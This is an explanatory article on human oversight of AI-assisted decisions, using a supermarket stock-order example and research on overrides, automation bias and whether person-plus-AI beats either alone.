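# Human oversight of AI-assisted decisions: when operators' judgement lowers the quality of optimised systems

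## What does it mean to put a person in charge of an AI-assisted decision?

In human oversight of AI-assisted decisions, software works out an answer to a case and a person can accept, change or reject it. Shops use this arrangement for prices and stock, hospitals for diagnoses, courts for bail, and welfare offices for claims. The software, called a decision support tool, scores, ranks or recommends, while a person makes the formal decision. Some tools only attach a number to a case, such as the risk that a patient will return to hospital. Others, called optimised systems, pick the option that scores best on a stated objective within stated constraints. The operator is the person who works with the tool case by case and may change its output. An override is an operator's replacement of the tool's recommendation with another decision.

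### A weekly stock order, step by step

Suppose a supermarket orders strawberries every Thursday for the following week. Each punnet costs the shop £1.50 and sells for £2.50, and staff throw away any left unsold at the end of the week.

First, a statistical model uses past sales, prices, public holidays and the weather outlook to forecast a spread of possible demand rather than a single figure. Suppose the spread is a bell curve centred on 400 punnets, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of width) of 80.

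The next component, the optimiser, turns the forecast into an order. If its objective is expected profit, it adds punnets as long as each extra one is profitable on average. A punnet earns £1.00 if a customer wants it and loses £1.50 if nobody does. If *p* is the probability that demand is high enough to reach that punnet, ordering it is profitable on average when *p* × 1.00 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 1.50, or when *p* is above 0.6. On this bell curve, *p* falls to 0.6 at about 380 punnets. The order also has a constraint, because the supplier packs strawberries in trays of 20, and 380 punnets make exactly 19 trays. The store manager sees "19 trays" on a screen, with one button to approve the order and another to edit it. Whatever she decides, later forecasts will use the week's sales.

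A person can act at several points along this chain. The manager can correct the inputs, for instance by adding a street festival missing from the data. Head office can change the objective. If it decides that empty shelves drive customers to a rival, and raises the cost of a missed sale from £1.00 to £2.50, the best order rises to about 425 punnets and stays higher in every ordinary week after that. The manager can also change only the output, this Thursday's 19 trays, without touching the inputs or the objective. Or somebody can review a season of orders, sales and waste in the autumn and revise the rules.

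Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, sort oversight in a similar way, by whether it happens at design time, at run time or at a later inspection. They note that laws and policies increasingly require run-time oversight. This consists of monitoring, which means noticing failures or biased results, and intervening, which means responding to them by overwriting the decision, changing an input or handing the matter to someone else.

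### Five roles for the operator

The phrase "a human makes the final decision" can describe quite different jobs. One way to tell them apart is to ask what happens to the strawberries if the person does nothing.

| Role | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding with advice | Makes the decision and consults the recommendation on the way | No order goes out |
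| Approving each output | Accepts, edits or rejects every recommendation | The recommended order waits |
| Monitoring and stepping in | Watches a process that runs by itself and interrupts it when something looks wrong | The order goes out |
| Handling referred cases | Decides only the cases that a rule or the software passes on | Routine orders go out, referred ones wait |
| Reviewing results in bulk | Examines many past decisions together and changes settings or rules | Past orders stand and future ones follow the same rules |

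Most people probably picture a person approving each output. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* gives a current example from software, where Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

In practice the roles overlap, and the operator may not know which one she has. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or just under 15 seconds an answer. Many still tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops were small and recorded how people experienced the work, so they don't show how many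 grading errors each approach would catch. Participants also said they needed a clear account of what their job was.

### The two errors an operator can make

An operator can let a wrong recommendation stand, which is a missed error. Suppose a fault closed the supermarket's tills for two days last week. Almost no strawberry sales were recorded on those days, so the forecast drops and the system recommends ordering 11 trays. The manager knows about the fault but is busy and approves the order, and the shelf is empty by the middle of the week.

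The opposite failure is a wrong override, in which the operator replaces a right recommendation with a wrong decision. In an ordinary week, the manager notices that the forecast is centred on 400 punnets but the recommended order is 380. She thinks the gap is a fault and raises the order to 420. The recommendation was right, because a wasted punnet costs the shop more than a missed sale, which puts the best order slightly below the middle of the forecast. Her 40 extra punnets cost the shop £10 on average.

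An override that is worse on average can still turn out well in a given week. If the week turns hot and 450 customers want strawberries, the manager's override will look shrewd, although it was a mistake given the information available on Thursday. Only a long run of orders can separate judgement from luck. The manager may have raised the order because she thinks empty shelves drive away regular customers. In that case, she disagrees with the system's objective, and changing one order at a time is a poor way to address that.

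Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, leads to missed errors. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, leads to wrong overrides. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary hospital tool that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, overseen by doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. It raises the question of how often those doctors could tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones. They could avoid every wrong override by approving everything, but then they would catch none of the tool's errors. Whether a human check is worth having depends on how often each kind of error occurs and how much harm it does.

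### Fitts, Meehl and Bainbridge on the division of labour

Psychologists were arguing about which jobs to leave to people long before there were AI systems to oversee. In 1951, a group of ten under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University studied this question for American air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) lists six things people did better than the machines of the day: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to a general rule) and exercising judgement. According to the report, machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once.

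Read literally, the Fitts list recommends automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people, as de Winter and Dodou (2011) explain in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They defend it as a decent approximation but grant that parts of it have aged. For example, machine learning has brought inductive reasoning to computers, and the strawberry forecast is a modest instance. Fitts himself was harsher, calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

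The same chapter of the 1951 report contains another argument, which has held up better. Fitts and his colleagues thought that people were, on the whole, poor monitors, because during long periods of inactivity they get bored, stop paying attention and sometimes fall asleep. But a controller who has to take over in an emergency needs to know what the traffic is doing and what it was doing shortly before. The group therefore proposed reversing the usual arrangement, so that machines would monitor people and stop them from breaking basic safety rules, such as the rule against assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They acknowledged that this was a hypothesis, and asked for studies of power plants and military lookout posts to test it.

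Judgement, the last item on the human side of the list, soon came under pressure from another direction. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a comparison of two ways of putting facts about a person together. In the clinical method a professional weighs them in his or her head. In the statistical method a formula or table combines them. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, recount that Meehl had about 20 such comparisons to go on, and that in every one the formula did as well as the professional or better. (He had scored one study for the clinicians; a later correction made it a tie.)

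In an early study in 1943, Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of new students' grades with those from an equation. The equation used two variables, an aptitude score and the high-school record. The counsellors had both, along with personality and interest tests, a long questionnaire and an interview with each student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

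By 1996 the count had reached 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate than the human judges in 64, about as accurate in 64, and less accurate in 8. A clear difference meant a margin such as 60% correct against 50%. Meehl was not a neutral judge of his own thesis, but the study designs favoured the professionals. In most studies they had all the formula's information and more, and in none did the formula have more than they did. The main limitation for oversight is that these studies compared a person with a formula, whereas an operator sees the formula's answer and may change it. Grove and Meehl had little patience with colleagues who replied that they "use both". They argued that somebody still has to combine the facts about each applicant or patient, either by formula or by judgement. An operator who is considering an override has to make the same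 choice.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined the work that automation leaves for people, mainly in industrial process plants but with some examples from aircraft. She observed that a designer who considers operators unreliable will automate what he can and leave them the tasks he cannot think how to automate. Operators then have to watch the automatic system and, when it fails, call someone more experienced or take over. People are bad at both watching and taking over. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is hard because manual skill fades without use, and operators need it when the process is behaving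 strangely and calls for more skill than usual.

Bainbridge's sharpest point is that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough for them, checking them is an "impossible task" for a human, who has no adequate standard for deciding which ones to accept.

The point about emergencies applies only weakly to a Thursday strawberry order. Bainbridge was writing about processes that can go wrong in seconds or minutes, and she granted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A store manager has time to ring the supplier. Bainbridge's point about checking applies almost fully, because a manager with thousands of products cannot rework every calculation and can only judge whether 19 trays looks about right. However, she argued from engineering cases and earlier experiments, and did not measure how often operators fail.

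### Why organisations keep a person anyway

One reason to put a person in charge is private information, facts about a case that the operator knows but the tool lacks. For example, the manager has heard that the school next door is holding its summer fair on Saturday. Such information may not improve decisions, however. Sarbin's counsellors knew a great deal that the equation left out, and their predictions were no better. Another reason is error correction. Faas and colleagues describe the human overseer as a fallback when a system malfunctions, and as someone who can spot inaccurate or discriminatory outputs. Both reasons are claims about the quality of decisions, so an organisation that keeps records can test them.

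Another reason to involve a person is legitimacy, which means that the people affected by a decision should be able to accept it as properly made. In-Mind cites a growing number of studies in which people felt more comfortable with AI in high-risk settings when a human took part. They expect a person to consider their circumstances, explain the result and perhaps change it if they argue well. Bainbridge had already noted that the public would not accept high-risk systems without a human component, and that automating the last few tasks may cost more than it is worth. The European Union's AI Act now requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But comfort can be misplaced. A patient may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even though the approval did not make it more accurate. Nor can the patient really appeal to a doctor who has no authority to change the diagnosis.

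Organisations also want accountability, which means that an identifiable person or body has a duty to explain a decision, answer for it and put it right. Whether naming an operator provides this depends on her position. Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions from earlier work by Sarah Sterz and others: an effective overseer has the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over her own conduct (she is not exhausted, for example) and the intention to do the job properly. The edit button gives the store manager the power to intervene. But if the screen shows only "19 trays", without the forecast or the costs, she lacks much of the knowledge, and head office learns very little from her approval about whether anyone checked the order.

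## When does a human check make decisions better, and when worse?

A human check raises accuracy when the operator fixes more of the tool's errors than she creates among its right answers. Three numbers determine whether she does. Let *a* be the tool's accuracy, meaning the share of its recommendations that are right. Let *c* be the share of its errors that the operator puts right, and *f* the share of its right recommendations that she wrongly overrides. The right decisions at the end are the good recommendations she left alone plus the bad ones she fixed:

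final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Without her, accuracy would simply be *a*. So the check helps only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *af*.

### A thousand cases

Suppose a tool with 90% accuracy handles 1,000 cases. The operator corrects half of its errors (*c* = 0.5) and overrules one in ten of its correct recommendations (*f* = 0.10). She therefore corrects 50 of the tool's 100 errors but overrules 90 of its 900 correct recommendations. This leaves 860 correct decisions, compared with 900 from the tool alone.

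This operator can tell good recommendations from bad ones to some extent. If she had picked her 140 overrides at random, about 14 would have been of wrong recommendations, but 50 were. However, the tool is right nine times for every time it is wrong, so she has nine times as many chances to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one. To break even at the same *c*, she would have to cut *f* to about 5.6%.

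A better tool leaves her less room. At 98% accuracy there are only 20 errors, and she corrects 10. She can therefore afford to spoil 10 of the 980 right answers, which is about 1%. If she goes on overruling one in ten, she spoils 98 and the total drops from 980 to 892. (The better tool still gives a better result than the old one, 892 against 860, but the check now wastes more of what the tool can do.)

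In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people can make an AI tool's decisions worse by trying to improve them. It gives examples from medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching, and cites a meta-analysis with similar findings. It still advises against removing the person, partly because accuracy could then never exceed the tool's own.

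### What the numbers look like in an experiment

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured each term of the formula in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people who had some experience buying or evaluating used cars, but were not dealers, to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from a language model, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

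Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. That makes *f* about 28%, *c* about 39% and final accuracy about 64%, below the 75% they would have reached by always agreeing. Like the imaginary operator, they were slightly better than chance at choosing which advice to override, since 32% of their overrides were of wrong advice, against an expected 25% for random overrides. They were amateurs who were never told whether their answers were right, so professionals might do better.

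The override rate alone is a poor measure of whether human checks improve decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which a tool is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Final accuracy is 100% if they override only wrong recommendations, but 33.3% if they override only right ones.

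Accuracy can also rise without people getting better at spotting wrong advice. When Mishra and colleagues added explanations and showed separate assessments of each car's photos and specifications, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but the share of wrong advice that participants overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Accuracy rose because participants agreed more often with a tool that was better than they were. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore distinguishes between the loss from following advice too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. Telling people to override less might eliminate the first loss but would not reduce the second.

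Other evidence suggests that some people, on some tasks, can tell good advice from bad quite well. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams with two AI systems to consult were misled in only 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right, and they missed 3.9% of the opportunities to take correct help. These rates are based on the team's answer rather than the tool's, so they can't be used directly in the formula.

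### When one error costs more than the other

So far every error has counted the same. Let *M* be the harm from a missed error and *W* the harm from a wrong override. The check is then worth having if (1 − *a*)*cM* is greater than *afW*. In the example with the 90% tool, the operator prevents 50 missed errors and makes 90 wrong overrides, so the check is worth having if a missed error does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a wrong override. With the 98% tool and the same habits, a missed error would have to do more than 9.8 times as much harm.

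In practice, the harm from a wrong decision usually depends on which kind of error it is. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) applies this to bail decisions. If *c*₁ is the harm from jailing someone who would not have committed a crime or failed to appear, and *c*₂ is the harm from releasing someone who does either, a judge who wants to minimise expected harm should release a defendant only if the probability of a crime or failure to appear is at most *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). If a bad release is four times as harmful as a needless detention, that threshold is 20%.

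Suppose the tool recommends release and the judge, who has good grounds to put the risk at 30%, overrides it. Seven out of ten such defendants would have behaved, so a plain count of errors will treat most of these overrides as mistakes, even though they were right given those costs. But an operator can also be too cautious. The strawberry optimiser already weighs waste against missed sales, so a manager who adds her own safety margin for the same reason counts those costs twice.

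### A 90% tool and an 80% expert

The formula takes *c* and *f* as given, but they depend on what the operator knows. In-Mind's imaginary hospital, where the tool is right about 90% of patients and the doctors about 80%, shows how. Suppose each diagnosis is a yes or a no, and the errors are independent, meaning that the doctor is no more likely to be wrong about a patient when the tool is wrong. In 100 patients, the average result looks like this:

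| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool right | 72 | 18 |
| Tool wrong | 8 | 2 |

The doctor and the tool disagree about 26 patients, and the tool is right about 18 of them. The doctor can't improve on the tool if she treats every disagreement alike. Accuracy falls to 80% if she always insists on her own view and stays at 90% if she always defers to the tool.

A doctor can improve on a tool that is 90% accurate if she knows when to trust her own judgement. Say she is 95% accurate on half of her patients, 65% accurate on the other half, and can tell which half a patient belongs to. If she overrides the tool only in the first half and follows it in the second, accuracy is 95% in the first and 90% in the second, or 92.5% overall. This is complementarity, where person and tool together do better than either alone. If their errors are independent and yes and no are equally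 common, she should override the tool whenever she is more than 90% sure.

This rule can fail when the errors aren't independent. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider people and tools whose confidence is calibrated, meaning that when they put a probability of 80% on something, it is true 80% of the time. They prove that if a fixed rule for turning these probabilities into yes-or-no decisions is guaranteed never to do worse than the *less* accurate party, it must, in effect, always follow the same party. Averaging the probabilities doesn't provide this guarantee, and neither does trusting whoever is more confident.

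Suppose a doctor is 95% sure of her diagnosis for each of 100 patients, and is right about 95 of them. The tool is right about 90% of patients in general, but these are easy cases and it gets 97 right. They disagree about eight patients, and she is right about three of them and the tool about five. If she overrules the tool on all eight, she gains three correct diagnoses and loses five. Her 95% was accurate for the whole group but too high for the cases where the tool disagreed.

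The theorem shows that every such rule fails in some situation, but not how often that happens in practice. Peng and colleagues also find that successful combinations work because either the errors are independent, which nobody can assume of a person and a tool, or somebody has learned from past cases which of the two tends to be right when they disagree. The one exception is that an operator who is justifiably certain can always override the tool, even without such records. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the main responsibility and letting the other correct only obvious mistakes.

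This limited role can still improve decisions. Suppose the operator of the tool that is right 98% of the time catches only a fifth of its errors and wrongly overrides one in a thousand of its right recommendations. In 1,000 decisions, she corrects four errors and introduces about one, so about 983 decisions are right instead of 980.

### What an operator can add

The pessimistic result depends on the operator seeing the same evidence as the tool and interpreting it less well. It may not hold when the operator has information the tool lacks. The store manager who knows that the tills broke down last week can correct that order with near certainty and leave ordinary weeks alone, so her *c* is high for this sort of error and her *f* is close to zero. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists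 performed better when given contextual information that the AI did not have, but did not improve on average when given the AI's predictions.

People are less able to improve on an AI's decisions when they have no information that the AI lacks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence, where a human check should matter most. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on the items it got wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

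An operator must also be willing to use what she knows. McLaughlin and Spiess model a judge who expects a personal penalty for a bad release if the tool advised against it. With the costs from the bail example, 1 for a needless detention and 4 for a bad release, she should release anyone below 20% risk. If going against the tool adds a penalty of 5 to a bad release, her threshold drops to 10%. She then detains a defendant whose answers in court persuaded her that his risk was only 15%, so what she learned from him doesn't change the decision.

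Even without better information, an operator can help if her errors differ from the tool's. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the tool each detect 70% of real cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. Because the disease is rare, a single alarm means only a 6.5% chance that the patient is ill, which is too low to justify treatment. If both raise the alarm, and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%, which may be high enough.

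Rare catastrophes are another reason to keep a check that lowers average accuracy. In the earlier example, the 98% tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and the operator fixes half of them but spoils 98 right answers. Suppose that one of the tool's errors is a disaster that does 200 units of harm, while each of its other errors and each wrong override does one unit. On average she prevents 109.5 units of harm and causes 98, so the check is worth having even though accuracy falls from 98% to 89.2%. This assumes that she is as likely to notice the disaster as any other error, and that her own overrides never cause one. Bainbridge's point that people are poor at staying vigilant when very little happens is a reason to doubt the first assumption. An experiment with a few dozen cases per person will rarely include such a disaster, so it can't settle whether the check is worth having.

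### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the doctor and the tool both raise the alarm because of the same shadow on an X-ray. If the tool responds to exactly what the doctor sees, its alarm adds no information and the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes it as an independent second opinion will believe the chance is 83.1%. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. The store manager makes this mistake when she hears that Saturday will be hot and adds three trays to an order that already allows for the weather.

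There is some evidence that people do this. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated the AI's predictions as statistically independent of their own information. In the used-car experiment, the same language model assessed the photos and the specifications, and the researchers arranged the listings so that advice was no more reliable when the two assessments agreed. Yet when participants could see them agree, they overrode 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they could not. Mishra and colleagues say they can't be sure why agreement was so persuasive.

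Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of what correlation neglect does to decisions. A person and a tool each estimate an unknown quantity, such as next week's demand, from a common pool of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the tool's clues that the person already has. Precision measures how good an estimate is (it is one divided by the variance of the error). Write τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, τ_H for the person's own information and τ_A for the tool's, and let *T* be the sum of the three. The average squared error is then

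- 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the person alone,
- 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the tool alone,
- 1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*² for a person who uses the tool and ignores the overlap.

If there were no overlap, the last expression would shrink to 1/*T*, which is lower than either of the others. The extra term is the price of shared evidence. Setting τ₀ and τ_H to 1 and the overlap to two-thirds gives these errors for a weak, a middling and a strong tool:

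| Tool's precision | Person alone | Tool alone | Person using tool | Lowest error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | Person alone |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | Person using tool |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | Tool alone |

Amin and colleagues call these regimes impairment, complementarity and automation. With the weak tool, the person double-counts so much that she would decide better without it. With the strong tool, the advice still improves her decisions, but she loses some of its value, so the organisation would do better to use the tool's answer directly.

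The overlap determines which arrangements can work best. When it is below one-half, even a weak tool improves the person's decisions, but a good enough tool does better without her. At higher overlap, combining the two helps over a narrower range of tool precision, and with these numbers that range disappears at three-quarters. From there on, whichever of the two is more precise should decide alone.

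Correlation neglect causes all of the harm in this model. A person who knew exactly which evidence she shared with the tool would never decide worse after seeing its advice, and handing the decision to the tool would never be the better choice. So the prediction that automation eventually becomes the better choice holds only if tools keep improving while people get no better at using them. The model also assumes that the person knows how accurate she and the tool are. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists made a further mistake by giving the AI's predictions too little weight. The 2023 version of their paper concluded that, unless these errors can be corrected, a hospital should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI.

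Nobody has yet established how large the overlap is in most workplaces, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring it to future work. A manager can at least check whether the forecast already accounts for her reason for changing an order. Its inputs include the weather, for example, but not the fact that the tills broke last week.

### When the objective leaves something out

All of this assumes that someone can tell which decision was right. The obvious standard for an optimised system is its own objective, but critics rightly point out that if the objective omits something that matters, an override can lower the measured score and still be the better decision.

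In the strawberry example, the value of the manager's override depends on the cost of a missed sale. Her override of 40 extra punnets loses the shop £10 on average if a missed sale costs £1.00, but gains £20 if the true cost, counting lost customers, is £2.50. In the second case, although she was right, her overrides would look like errors in head office's records week after week.

The omission may also affect operators who don't override the system. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw a risk score became too sensitive to risk and neglected other factors that mattered. Legitimacy, one of the reasons for keeping a person involved, isn't about the accuracy of decisions.

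But an operator can also use this objection to defend any bad override, by pointing to some benefit that nobody measured. McLaughlin and Spiess distinguish the loss to the organisation or to society from the loss the decision-maker feels personally. A judge who jails someone to avoid criticism is reducing only her personal loss, which the tool's objective rightly omits.

Researchers can separate these possibilities if they state beforehand what the objective is thought to leave out. For the strawberries, that might be how many regular customers come back. Head office could let managers override the recommended order in randomly chosen weeks, send it unchanged in the others, and compare returning customers as well as profit. Where no outcome is available, independent experts can judge the decisions without knowing which came from the tool. Similarly, in Mishra and colleagues' used-car study,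 three automotive experts decided whether each price was reasonable without seeing the AI's advice or the sales website's own rating.

Head office can also work out how much the missing factor would have to be worth to justify the override. The manager's 40 extra punnets break even when a missed sale costs the shop £1.50. Each missed sale loses £1.00 of profit, so her override is justified if each disappointed customer also costs the shop more than 50p in future business. Head office can try to estimate this loss of future business and include it in the objective. If the manager was worried about regular customers, she should then mostly stop overriding. If she keeps adding two trays to every order, she probably had some other reason.

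## Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

On average, people and AI together do not beat the better of the two, at least in decision tasks. People tend to decide better with an AI tool than without one, but the tool often does better still when nobody changes its answers. This average combines very different tasks, though, and in most of the experiments people had little chance to learn when to trust the tool.

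### 106 experiments with three scores each

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Papers qualified only if they were in English, reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together, and included enough statistics to calculate the size of the effect. The search produced 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, because many researchers had tried several versions of a tool or measured performance in several ways.

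Vaccaro and colleagues compared results on different scales using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If participants' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that person and tool together scored 2.3 points below the benchmark.

That was the result when the benchmark was the better of the two, person or AI (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). When the benchmark was people alone, *g* was +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), or 6.4 points higher on the same test. A hospital's doctors could therefore do better with an AI tool than without it, even though the tool would do better alone. The comparison with people alone is the useful one where law or ethics rules out full automation. If the hospital could leave the decision to either the doctors or the tool, it needs the comparison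 with the better of the two.

The negative result is fairly robust. Leaving out any single experiment keeps the estimate between −0.28 and −0.19, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that researchers had held back unfavourable results. They did find such signs for the comparison with people alone, so +0.64 may be too high. The comparison with the better of the two is slightly biased against the combination. When person and AI are about equally good, luck helps determine which scores higher in a given experiment, so the higher score is a slightly too demanding benchmark.

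### Who was better to begin with

The results varied enormously, and sampling error explains very little of the variation. Two features of the experiments explain some of the rest:

| Experiments | *g* against the better of the two | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better than people at the start | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
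| People better than AI at the start | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as when they classify deepfakes, forecast demand or diagnose patients (MIT Sloan, *Humans and AI*, 2024). In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a summary or an image. Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, which was too few to establish a gain, but the difference from decision tasks was statistically significant.

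The third row matters most for optimised systems, since organisations usually buy them expecting better decisions than their staff make. In those experiments, people did better with the AI than without it (*g* = +0.74), but still much worse than the AI alone.

One experiment in the collection changed only the task, keeping the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI on pictures of birds. By the formula in the previous section, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors about birds, and more if they also overrode some of its right answers.

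Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. A simpler explanation for the hotel reviews is that participants had almost nothing to add, since a score of 55% on a fake-or-genuine question is little better than guessing.

On average, neither explaining the AI's answer nor displaying its confidence made a significant difference. In more than 95% of the cases, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The meta-analysis therefore provides extensive evidence on this usual form of oversight but very little on other ways of dividing the work.

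### Thirty cases and no feedback

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 74 studies in the meta-analysis. Participants usually had one session and no practice, and the median number of cases was 30. Only 10 studies gave any participants the right answers as they went along. Without that feedback, an operator can't discover where the tool is weak or where her own judgement is.

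With this feedback, person and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = +0.12, 95% interval −0.28 to +0.34). Without it, they did worse (*g* = −0.17, interval −0.37 to 0.00). Berger and colleagues put the probability that feedback is associated with better results at 84%, which they call tentative.

The contrast was sharper when participants also saw explanations of the AI's answers. Explanations were associated with a clear loss without feedback (−0.31, −0.48 to −0.11) and a possible gain with it (+0.30, −0.18 to +0.48). This could be why explanations seemed useless in the original analysis. Explanations help operators only if they can find out whether the ones they believed were sound, and most participants had no way to do this.

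The evidence for this is limited. Only 24 effect sizes came from conditions that combined explanations with feedback, and none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose easier tasks or more motivated people. Berger and colleagues controlled for the other features that Vaccaro's team had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. They still describe their result as correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

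Their objection also has less force where people get no feedback at work either. A supermarket finds out every week how many strawberries it sold and threw away, and can show the manager how her changes turned out. But a radiologist who declares an X-ray normal may never hear what happened to the patient, so an experiment without feedback is quite realistic for her.

### From the first day to the second year

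Operators also change as they get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi's *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, of which only 51 dealt with this change in any way. It proposes measuring four effects separately.

Take a group of doctors six months after a trial begins, and suppose that they would diagnose

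- 80% of patients correctly if they had never had the tool,
- 86% if they received it for the first time today,
- 83% if they had used it all along,
- 76% if they had used it all along and lost it today.

The *immediate effect* is the gain from first contact, here 86 − 80 = +6 points. The *habituation effect* is the change with long use, 83 − 86 = −3. Their sum is the *global effect*, 83 − 80 = +3, which is what the hospital gets in the long run. The *skilling effect*, 76 − 80 = −4, is the change in the doctors' own ability. A laboratory session of 30 cases approximately measures the immediate effect and gives almost no information about the others.

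Many trials randomise, for each patient, whether the doctor sees the tool's advice. Wang and Baiocchi show that this biases the results when exposure to the tool changes how doctors behave, because habits formed on assisted cases carry over to unassisted ones. They recommend that some doctors have the tool throughout, some never have it, and the rest gain or lose it on staggered dates.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies more than 100,000 scans read by nearly 400 radiologists after a hospital system introduced a tool that flags pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year.

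The radiologists may have learned that the alarms were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them properly. The rate of agreement is consistent with both explanations. Patient mortality did not change, but it is a crude measure of whether radiologists read individual scans correctly. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. An average across radiologists hides this variation, which matters because each patient depends on the judgement of only one.

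### An option to adjust the forecast

While the meta-analysis compares scores across many designs, Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, isolated the effect of the operator's power to edit. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. They had nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject, and earned more for accurate predictions.

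Participants submitted forecasts of 20 students' percentile ranks, in four blocks. Before each block, they chose to receive forecasts from either a statistical model or another person. They knew that the two sources were equally accurate, with an average error of 15 to 20 percentile ranks, and the researchers had picked nearly identical forecasts from each. One group of 108 had to submit the forecasts unchanged, while the other 184 participants could change them.

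The first group chose the model 66% of the time. The option to adjust the forecast raised this by 7 percentage points, and those who had it also felt more confident in their predictions. However, their predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 ranks compared with 17.4 for those who couldn't adjust the forecast, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.04).

Participants changed 63% of the forecasts, but they changed the worst ones slightly less often than the rest. Sele and Chugunova looked separately at the worst quarter of forecasts, which missed the student's true rank by at least 26 places. Participants adjusted 60% of these and 64% of the others. When they made an adjustment, they also moved the worst forecasts less, by 9.6 ranks compared with 11.3 for the others.

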